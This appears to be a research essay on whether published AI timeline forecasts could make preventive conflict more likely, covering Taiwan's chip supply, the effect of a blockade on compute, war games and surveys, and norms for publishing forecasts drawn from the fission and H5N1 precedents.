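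Chips are an obvious place to apply pressure because very few factories make the best ones, and a new factory takes years to build. China could also increase the pressure gradually, starting by inspecting a few cargo ships to see how others react, which would not be possible with a missile strike on a data centre in Texas. Because Taiwan is not American territory, coercion there seems less likely to bring immediate nuclear retaliation than an attack on the American homeland, though it could still start a war with the United States.

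### What comes from Taiwan

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but don't make them. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon wafers, which are then cut into pieces called logic dies. A packaging plant joins the dies to stacks of fast memory through thousands of tiny connections. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and also assembles the final packages. Most of the memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron.

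Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips vary. Global Taiwan Institute (2026) says TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, while Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis in Insurance Journal (2026), puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%. The two probably define "most advanced" differently. Taiwan's share of AI chips is closer to the higher figure.

Packaging matters as much as fabrication. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. A country that learned to make the dies would still have to package them, and it would need the firms that turn chips into working machines. According to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on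 150 suppliers in Taiwan.

### Plants elsewhere

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab near Phoenix, Arizona. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company also promised another $100 billion for its American operations, on top of $265 billion already committed. The site is due to have 12 plants, at least two of them for packaging, but most are years away. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab was increasing production, that the second would start receiving equipment at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027, and that TSMC was preparing the ground for the fourth.

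The chip analyst Handel Jones told The New York Times that Arizona supplies only about 10–12% of TSMC's output. According to the Taiwanese news site SETN's account of the interview, Jones said the Arizona plant makes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000–300,000 advanced wafers in Taiwan, and is about two generations behind the best Taiwanese plants. It will probably stay behind, because Taiwanese rules require TSMC's foreign plants to lag by at least one generation. For now, the finished dies also go back to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to package them in Arizona, and in June it signed a ten-year agreement with the American firm Amkor to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

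TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, the site of 13 of the 25 plants it is building worldwide in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026). Donald Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the American plants will matter much before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water. The argument depends on that stage coming soon, as it does in the timeline scenarios.

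### What China can make

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI expects this to leave its chips with about half the transistor density of TSMC's until at least 2030. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with as much computing power on paper as 880,000 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022. Nvidia's output for the year should equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of it. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's share could stay at around 1% through 2028.

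Huawei's current chip output depends partly on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 used dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiles in 2026. China also relies on smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

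### How much computing power a halt would remove

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the computing power of the world's installed chips grows at the same rate and no chips retire. A stock of 100 today would be 250 in a year. If all production stopped for that year, the stock would still be 100, or 40% of what it would have been. If only 80% of production stopped, the remaining fifth would add 30 of the expected 150, bringing the stock to 130, or 52% of what it would have been.

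More generally, if the stock would have grown by a factor *g* during the halt and a share *s* of new supply stops, the fraction left at the end is

(1 + (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1)) / *g*.

| Halt | Stock left, compared with no halt |
|---|---|
| All supply, 6 months | 63% |
| All supply, 1 year | 40% |
| 80% of supply, 1 year | 52% |
| All supply, 2 years | 16% |
| All supply, 1 year, if the stock would have tripled | 33% |

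A full one-year halt sets the stock back by a year, and an 80% halt sets it back by eight to nine months. The last row is there because sales and the installed stock can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

The calculation overstates the slowdown in some ways. Companies would still have chips in warehouses and on order from outside Taiwan, and engineers would keep getting more out of the same hardware. Governments could also move existing chips to the most important projects. If the leading laboratories used a quarter of the world's compute (an invented figure), they could make up for the whole year's halt by raising their share to 62.5%. Other users would have less compute, but the project that frightened Beijing might not slow down at all.

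In other ways the calculation understates the loss. If a tenth of today's chips failed or retired during the year, 37.5% of the expected stock would be left instead of 40%. The newest chips also matter more for some uses. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a full halt to new chips could leave only about 22% of the expected capacity for agents. Production would also be unlikely to return to normal as soon as a blockade ended, and the setback could last much longer if the plants were destroyed. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of processors would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

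### Who would lose more

Export controls already limit what China can buy, so it would lose fewer AI chips than the United States if Taiwan's production stopped. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If production stopped in a year when both countries' stocks would normally grow 2.5-fold, and the Arizona plant supplied a tenth of the usual American additions, the American stock would grow by 15%. China's would grow faster. If smuggled chips are a third of its compute, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and another year of Huawei output at the 2026 level would add about 44%.

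The American lead would then shrink from about 7.2:1 to about 5.8:1, or to 5:1 if nobody outside Taiwan could package the Arizona dies. Even these ratios are generous to China, because they assume that Huawei can find as much memory after its stockpiles run out. A year's halt would therefore hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones but still leave the United States far ahead.

Cars, phones and machine tools need chips too, and Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as that of the United States. Chinese leaders who cut off Taiwan to slow American AI would have to accept heavy losses in Chinese industries that have little to do with AI.

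### Why a forecast could make a blockade more attractive

Suppose China's leaders accept a forecast that the United States will have a decisive strategic advantage in two years, and believe that this depends on chips TSMC hasn't made yet. A blockade of Taiwan would keep those chips out of American data centres and might postpone the advantage. Leaders who would otherwise see a blockade as a way to put pressure on Taiwan and slow an American industry might now see it as a way to protect China's independence. Seizing the island could seem better still, since China might gain TSMC's plants as well as deny them to the United States.

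In the earlier bargaining example, a state certain of a coming shift did best to wait until the last year before the shift to attack. A blockade has to start sooner, because chips already installed keep working. On the assumptions above, a blockade that began two years before the forecast date would leave the United States with 16% of the compute it would otherwise have had by then. Starting one year before would leave 40%, and starting three months before would leave about 80%. The nearest forecasts are therefore less dangerous for Taiwan than some later ones. A government that expected an American breakthrough within months would gain little from a blockade and might turn to sabotage instead.

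New chip plants outside Taiwan create a second deadline for a Chinese blockade. Once plants in Arizona can make and package enough chips, a blockade will do much less harm to American AI, so a Chinese leadership that planned one would want to act before then. But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, and a blockade is likely to lose its effect slowly.

### Reasons for Beijing to hold back

Bloomberg Economics puts the cost of a war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. China's GDP would fall by 11% and America's by 6.6%. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports Bloomberg's earlier estimates of $5 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war. Leaders would accept such losses to delay American superintelligence by a year or so only if they expected to lose much more from it.

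A forecast that makes Taiwan's chips seem decisive might tempt China to act, but it could also increase the risk that acting would lead to war with the United States. An American president who believed that America's future depended on those chips would have more reason to break a blockade. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The risk of war could deter China less if Americans later came to think they could manage without Taiwan.

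China's interest in Taiwan is much older than advanced AI. Unification is part of what the Communist Party calls national rejuvenation, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. Hsiao adds that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. This would be a strange policy for a government that wanted Taiwan mainly for its fabs. It is weaker evidence against a blockade meant to cut off other countries' chips, because China would lose less from one if it had already stopped using TSMC.

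Finally, according to the LessWrong essay, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. Even intact plants would need imported machines and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers, which an occupying army would struggle to obtain. This is a strong argument against invading to acquire the chips, but it does little to discourage a government that only wants to deny them to America, since destroying the plants would achieve that.

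China is therefore unlikely to attack Taiwan purely to slow American AI. A forecast could have more influence if China and the United States were already in a crisis over Taiwan for other reasons. Chinese leaders deciding whether to lift a blockade might then count the delay to American AI as a reason to keep it in place.

### The comparison with the 1941 oil embargo

American chip controls resemble the oil embargo on Japan in that a rival withholds something the target country can't easily make for itself. Japan's fleet would eventually have stopped moving because ships use up their oil. But China's existing chips will go on working, so the controls slow its progress without taking away abilities it already has. Old chips do lose value as better ones appear. Epoch AI found that developers typically publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip about four years after the chip's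 release.

The chip controls are also much leakier than the oil embargo was. Chinese companies can buy weaker chips, smuggle better ones or use Huawei's, and Washington partly loosened its rules in late 2025. Japan could hope to replace the lost oil by capturing wells in the Dutch East Indies, but China couldn't count on capturing Taiwan's chip plants intact.

A shortage of AI chips, unlike a lack of oil, threatens a country's survival only if advanced AI will be as powerful as the scenarios suggest. A Chinese leader who doubts this can treat the export controls as an expensive trade dispute, but one who accepts it may see them as an attempt to disarm China. Forecasts could therefore make the comparison with oil more accurate by persuading Chinese leaders that AI will be that powerful.

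The comparison with Japan fits a Chinese blockade better than American export controls. A blockade would cut off most of America's new AI chips at once, with no domestic substitute ready, and the United States would have to decide whether to fight for its supply, as Japan did. But it would be in a much stronger position than Japan was, with far more chips than any other country and a larger economy than China's. That would allow it to wait, though it might also make American leaders more confident of winning.

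### Coercion short of a blockade

China has already used its own control over supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for related magnets. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to halt production lines. In October it announced much broader rules, under which officials would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export restrictions.

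Beijing was responding to tariffs and American export controls, and nothing suggests that an AI forecast influenced it. The episode shows that China has a tool that is much easier to use than a blockade. It can impose restrictions within days, without sending ships, and lift them as part of a bargain. If Beijing became alarmed about American AI, it would probably try restrictions again before it tried force. They should become less effective with use, however, since each one encourages other countries to open their own mines and refineries.

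Besides rare earths, China has leverage through printed circuit boards, on which manufacturers mount chips. The USCC, the congressional commission that called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, reports in *Chained to China* (2025) that China controls about half of the world's production. It thinks losing this supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. A cut-off could also delay new data centres, but it would hurt Chinese exporters and wouldn't affect computers already running.

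In its "Justice Mission 2025" exercise near Taiwan, China practised blockading important ports, according to Voronoi. Such drills put pressure on Taiwan and could also hide preparations for a real blockade, which would leave the United States less time to respond.

### Current estimates of the risk

The Bloomberg analysis from February 2026 didn't consider a war imminent, and a month later American intelligence agencies reported that China had no current plan to invade in 2027. The LessWrong essay quotes more worrying odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. It calls the 2027 figure a bit high. The essay gives Xi's age as 72, so the odds date from before mid-June 2026. They also appear to exclude blockades, the form of coercion most relevant to chips.

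If there is no invasion by the end of 2027, the two figures imply a chance of about 19% over the following two years, so the bettors don't seem to expect the danger to pass after 2027. None of these estimates shows how much of the risk comes from AI, and the essay suggests that little of it does. It argues that forecasters too readily assume a war over Taiwan would be about AI, when Xi might well act before he takes AGI seriously. It predicts that if leaders on either side came to believe in AGI during such a war, attacks on chip plants and data centres would follow, because the two countries would already be fighting.

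## Experiments, war games and surveys

No one has yet observed a government deciding whether to attack a rival over AGI, but researchers have put other people in roughly that position. Laboratory games reduce the choice to money and known odds, so the experimenter can calculate what a rational player should do. Tabletop exercises include details such as Taiwan, spies and chip factories, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the players chose well.

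### Preventive war for a dollar a round

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for university students, without a story about states or armies. Two players share a resource worth a dollar in each round. Player A offers player B a share, and B accepts or refuses. Refusing is the equivalent of war. Both players lose 20 cents, and a computer draws a winner, who keeps the whole resource for the rest of the game. B has a 70% chance of winning the draw in the first round, but only 30% from the second round on. Both players know this before they start.

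The two versions of the game differed only in the chance of continuing after each round, which was 70% or 30%. At 70%, B will probably have to bargain from weakness later. Even if A gives up the entire dollar in the first round, accepting is worth only about $1.56 to B over the whole game, while fighting at once is worth $2.13, so in theory B should always fight. At 30%, the weak rounds will probably never come. Fighting is then worth 80 cents, and B does at least as well by accepting any first offer of 73 cents or more. In theory, A should therefore make such an offer and no pair should fight.

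In each version, 36 students played everyone else in their session of 12, then played them all again. In the second pass, players refused 63% of first offers in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one. This 12-point difference is in the predicted direction, but it is far smaller than 100 points, and chance could explain it (one-sided *p* = 0.08). The difference was larger among offers of at least half the resource, where players refused 61% in the longer game and 45% in the shorter one.

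More than a third of the players who should have fought didn't, and about half of those who could have had a good peaceful deal fought anyway. Stingy offers explain some of the unnecessary fights. In the shorter game, A offered an average of 63 cents in the second pass, which was ten cents too little. If American leaders were similarly slow to see how much a frightened rival needed, they could end up in a conflict that a better offer would have prevented.

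The difference between the versions was larger in the second pass than in the first, which Tingley attributes to learning. Heads of government would not be able to practice first. Fighting also cost only a fifth of one round's prize, so the result is more relevant to deniable sabotage than to war between nuclear powers.

Every player received the same perfectly accurate forecast, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of forecasts. Tingley varied how much the future mattered and kept the coming shift in power the same. A longer game also means a longer period of weakness for the side losing power, so the nearest equivalent in an AI scenario is the claim that a lead will last, and the result is mildly worrying for scenarios that make that claim.

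A small change to Tingley's game would make it a better test of how forecasts affect decisions to fight. B would be told only that the shift will happen with some probability, and that if it doesn't happen by the second round it never will. With Tingley's numbers and a 70% chance of continuing, B should fight only if the probability is above about 39%. An experimenter could give some players a forecast of 20% and others 60%, make some of the forecasts unreliable, and count how many players changed their minds. Tingley's results suggest that some would, though probably far fewer than the theory predicts.

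### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They move up a chart of technologies towards AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8–12 players. At least 39 included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

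The side in second place attacked "in quite a few games" to keep the leader from reaching the top of the chart. One example is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's research, or to steal it if they can. Armed force seldom mattered before the end of a game. When it did, it usually involved Taiwan or a naval blockade, which slowed AI down without deciding the outcome. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Theft of models and research was among the most common events, and players seemed to feel that cyberattacks broke fewer norms than military force.

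Governments sometimes attacked because the leading companies on the other side were neglecting safety, not only because they feared losing power. China did this more often, when two American companies were racing each other and cutting precautions.

"Quite a few" is hard to turn into a rate because the facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the others they relied mostly on memory, and they probably remembered the games that ended violently better. The three facilitators had also designed the game and ruled on what each move achieved. One way for a government to win was to accumulate military or cyber power. The most advanced AI was printed on the chart, so no team had reason to doubt that someone could build it, and the games can't show what difference that belief made.

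A magazine report, *Beyond human control* (2025), describes a session in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played a war game. About an hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That judgement may be sensible, but it was the moderator's and did not reflect any decision by the players representing China.

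### Officials and a twelve-month deadline

RAND's exercises are more relevant to the question, because one of them gives participants a target date for AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants advise an American president. Intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. RAND ran the scenario six times.

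The participants saw that they would have to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable were true, rather than simply accept the date, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. In the exercise, the news came from America's own intelligence agencies. A scenario on a foreign website would presumably meet more doubt.

Participants disagreed about what AGI would give the first country to have it, and this affected what they recommended. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, faster than normal government procedure would allow. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were more willing to give up some of America's lead for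 an understanding with Beijing.

This is the best evidence from any of the exercises that beliefs about AGI change choices. It suggests that a scenario's claim about decisive advantage may matter more than its date, since RAND gave every participant the same 12-month timeline. But RAND didn't assign these beliefs at random, and someone who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to expect a lasting advantage and to favour a hard line. Many of the "aggressive" measures participants discussed were also domestic, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data for AI companies.

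RAND had run nine scenarios, including the moonshot one, a total of 52 times when Girven, who works on the programme, described it. Each run took two hours, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per run. They included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a different scenario, about an AI-designed virus, whose 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. These players are much closer to real decision-makers than Tingley's students were. But Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, and two hours is a short time to decide how to respond to a rival superpower.

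### The games behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people when they wrote *AI 2027*. Some of the Chinese and American behaviour in the scenario may have come from those exercises, so the two may not be separate evidence that states will turn to sabotage. If players read *AI 2027* before an exercise and then behave as its characters do, agreement between the exercise and the scenario is even weaker evidence.

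The group's later games, which can last more than six hours, vary the governments' attitudes. In one version, the American leadership is unusually competent and alarmed about AI, and leads an international effort to pause it. In another, the Chinese leadership is the competent and alarmed one, and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Comparing the two versions could show how much such beliefs matter, but only over many sessions, because in a few sessions with different players, one forceful person on the Chinese team might make more difference than the instructions.

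### Who plays Beijing

Of the 35 in-person games of Intelligence Rising, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none were in China. Most players came through networks of people already interested in AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team was usually more consistent and more careful about catastrophic risk than the American team. This could equally reflect either how one-party governments behave or how British graduate students imagine they behave. In RAND's moonshot exercise, China's decision is scripted, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to an aggressive American move.

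In *Red Kraken*, a war game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held in July 2026, members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent drew on Chinese military doctrine and past cyber incidents linked to China. It attacked the networks that move American forces and supplies to port, and measured success mainly by the time it gained. The game dealt with mobilisation for a conventional crisis and did not involve AGI. An agent built from past incidents and doctrine will tend to repeat them, which is useful for studying problems China has faced before. It is less useful for studying superintelligence, because there is no doctrine on it to learn from.

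Players of any nationality also know that the war is simulated and will end that day. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, whose cities could be destroyed. It might also make them calmer, since they aren't exhausted or afraid of being overthrown.

### Whether a scenario changes its audience

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that, after years of running the game, their worry about a direct military conflict over AI had "grown significantly". They had also become more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. But there were only three of them, they had helped to write the game, and they had spent far longer with it than a minister would spend on a published forecast.

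No published study appears to have shown an AI forecast to some people, withheld it from others, and compared their support for using force. There also seem to be no polls asking the public in either country about preventive strikes on a rival's AI projects. The basic experiment would be cheap. Some respondents would read an ordinary article about AI. The rest would read one of 16 versions of a forecast, with a near or distant date, a lasting or temporary lead, hostile or peaceful use of that lead, and a named weak point or none. Each option would appear in half the versions, so every forecast reader's answers would help measure the effects of all four features.

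Respondents would then say which actions they supported, ranging from export restrictions to espionage, cyberattack, a blockade or a missile strike. They should also say what they now believed about AI, because a forecast might change those beliefs without changing support for force. Another group would read the same claims presented as a summary from their own intelligence service. If adding the published forecast to that summary made no difference, the result would support the view that governments with good spies have little to learn from a think tank. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

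Suppose that 10% of people support a strike after reading an ordinary article and 15% after reading a forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group. Online survey companies can easily recruit that many Americans. In China, the authorities would have to tolerate a survey about attacking the United States, and respondents might give whatever answer seemed patriotic. The public doesn't decide on preventive strikes in either country, so retired officials and military officers would be better subjects, though there are far fewer of them.

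It is hard to get a large sample from war games because a whole table of players produces one decision. With 25 games that included a forecast and 25 that didn't, the organisers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to more than half in the share of games ending in the use of force. The exercise on Chinese AGI that CNAS recommends could still be a start. The organisers would only have to give half the groups a briefing that named a year for AGI and the other half a briefing that didn't.

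## Norms for publishing forecasts that rivals will read

Nobody has yet measured whether a published forecast makes its readers more willing to attack, so forecasters have to decide what to publish without knowing how dangerous it is. Clark describes people who work on AI policy as "caught in a trap". Whether countries fight over AI probably depends on whether their leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will be enormously powerful, and a good briefing could convince them. Clark writes that most people would call it crazy to keep policymakers in the dark, but he doesn't find that reply conclusive.

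Clark repeats the RAND study's remedy of making data centres harder to attack, which would help regardless of what leaders believed. He doesn't conclude that experts should keep quiet, and in the same newsletter, reviewing a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, he writes that "people should say what they think".

### Reasons to hold back

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A timeline scenario fits this definition awkwardly, because nobody knows yet whether it is true, but Bostrom's categories still help explain how such a scenario could do harm.

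An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without any technical detail. One example is the claim that a few months' lead could be decisive. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. An adversary must search among countless ways to do harm for the best ones, and a debate about a country's worst weakness makes that search easier. A story in which one huge data centre decides the race could draw attention to such a site, even though satellites can already see it. Bostrom also warns that a vivid account can provoke reactions that dry prose would not, which applies more to *AI 2027* than to a table of probabilities.

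Bostrom doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of publishing. He warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because banning a book makes people want to read it, and an adversary who notices that something is being kept secret will assume it is valuable.

A narrower objection is to describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argue that the story of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to neglect safety or could make conflict more likely. They look for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly holds that the "arms race" story misjudges the risks of AI and adds new ones. A forecaster could accept these arguments and still publish dates. The idea that AI brings dominance is older than the scenarios. Vladimir Putin said in 2017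 that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and by 2019, according to CNAS, that view was common in the world's capitals.

### Reasons to publish

Publication lets people outside governments and AI companies take part in decisions that will affect them. It also exposes mistakes. Critics have attacked the assumptions behind *AI 2027*, and its model and dates have been revised in public. Fewer readers could have found the errors in a secret forecast, and ministers might have relied on it for longer.

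*Radical Optionality*, an online essay about regulating AI, argues that governments build the necessary expertise so slowly that waiting for certainty may leave them too little time to prepare. Amodei recalls that it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. If persuasion is that slow, experts who don't speak up until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. His experience also suggests that a typical forecast alarms fewer officials than its critics fear.

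In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps gives a strategic reason for openness. She writes that deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, so a long wait for AGI would give governments more chances to misjudge each other and decide that striking soon is safer than waiting.

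Kreps assumes moderate openness, in which governments can see test results and the scale of training but not the models' inner design. A timeline scenario provides little of this information, so her argument supports publishing measurements, such as METR's time horizons, more strongly than publishing stories about which state will dominate. She also admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. Ambiguity can sometimes deter, too. Bostrom notes that a threat to take steps that might lead to nuclear war depends on uncertainty about how a crisis would unfold, which may be partly why the superpowers kept their postures vague.

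Others would say that withholding a forecast changes little, because rival governments can make it themselves. Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would need a facility "easily observed by satellite", which would inevitably raise alarm. Chinese analysts can also read METR's results and extend the trend. American intentions would be harder to work out, since satellite photographs can't show what Washington would do with a lead. Forecasters who publish scenarios to alert Washington, which has excellent analysts of its own, also can't easily claim that Beijing will learn nothing from those scenarios.

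### The physicists' silence

Scientists have tried withholding results from a rival. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others, starting a chain reaction that could power a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the plan he and his friends proposed to laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them.

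Leading British physicists and the American group closest to the subject promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They strongly doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they expected to lose credit and funding to whoever broke it. A mistaken news release had also led them to think that Americans had already published a similar result. In April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research programmes began in both countries.

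A second attempt to restrict fission papers succeeded in 1940, as the German army was overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which would show the sensitive ones to only a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and the government took no part. Earlier, Enrico Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

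But Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, and concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, as Pais (1990) recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter might have played some role in Stalin's decision to start a project. Golovin also said, in a remark that Ptak quotes at second hand, that the lack of any American response to one of Flerov's discoveries helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

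Spies probably mattered more than Flerov's letter, which probably would not have been enough by itself, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Moscow did not act on it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. On 28 September 1942, after Moscow had also heard about German work, Stalin ordered research to begin.

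AI forecasters have been publishing for years, so a sudden silence could alarm a rival, as the absence of fission papers from journals alarmed Flerov. If several forecasters stopped at once, an analyst in Beijing might conclude that Washington had recruited them or that AGI was close. Forecasters would also gain less from secrecy than Fermi did. German scientists tried and failed to establish what his carbon measurement showed, while most timeline forecasts extend trends that anyone can look up.

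### The flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. The board's first reviewers received the papers by courier with instructions to destroy them afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. That December the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

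The board changed its mind in March 2012, after it had read revised papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's after corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths*, also gave a practical reason for the change, saying that the board had found no good way to pass the withheld details to foreign scientists who needed them and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

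Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board was advisory and had no legal authority over publication, and that later American policies, including the one issued in 2024, cover only research that the government funds. The Dutch government, by contrast, looked into using export controls to block Fouchier's paper, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

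A similar board would find a forecast harder to edit than a flu paper. An editor can remove the method for making a flu virus spread between mammals and keep the finding that it can. The alarming part of a scenario is usually its conclusion, which an editor can't remove without defeating the purpose of publishing it. The NSABB also favoured open publication unless readers could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. Few timeline scenarios would meet either condition. The classified briefing is a more useful model, because officials could tell forecasters how a rival had interpreted earlier scenarios.

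### Public and secret estimates

Governments face the same problem when they publish a summary of secret intelligence. In October 2002, five months before invading Iraq, the American government released a white paper based on a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons. In the classified version, State Department analysts saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The white paper left out their dissent and said that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, which made it more alarming than the classified version.

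In December 2007 the US government published the main judgements of an intelligence estimate on Iran. Intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and that it would probably be able to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. The public text included the view of State Department analysts, who thought this unlikely before 2013. George W. Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action. Publication seems to have made a preventive attack harder, although the finding that the weapons programme had stopped probably mattered more than the range of dates.

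Disagreement among analysts is normal. Holloway (1996) writes that in the late 1940s, American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb differed widely. A summary that gives only one date hides such disagreement from readers at home and abroad.

### What forecasters could do

No institution reviews AI forecasts before publication. Many authors post them on their own websites, so there is no small group of editors to ask for restraint, as the physicist Gregory Breit did with fission research in 1940. American law also makes it very hard for the government to block a publication in advance, so any norms would have to be voluntary.

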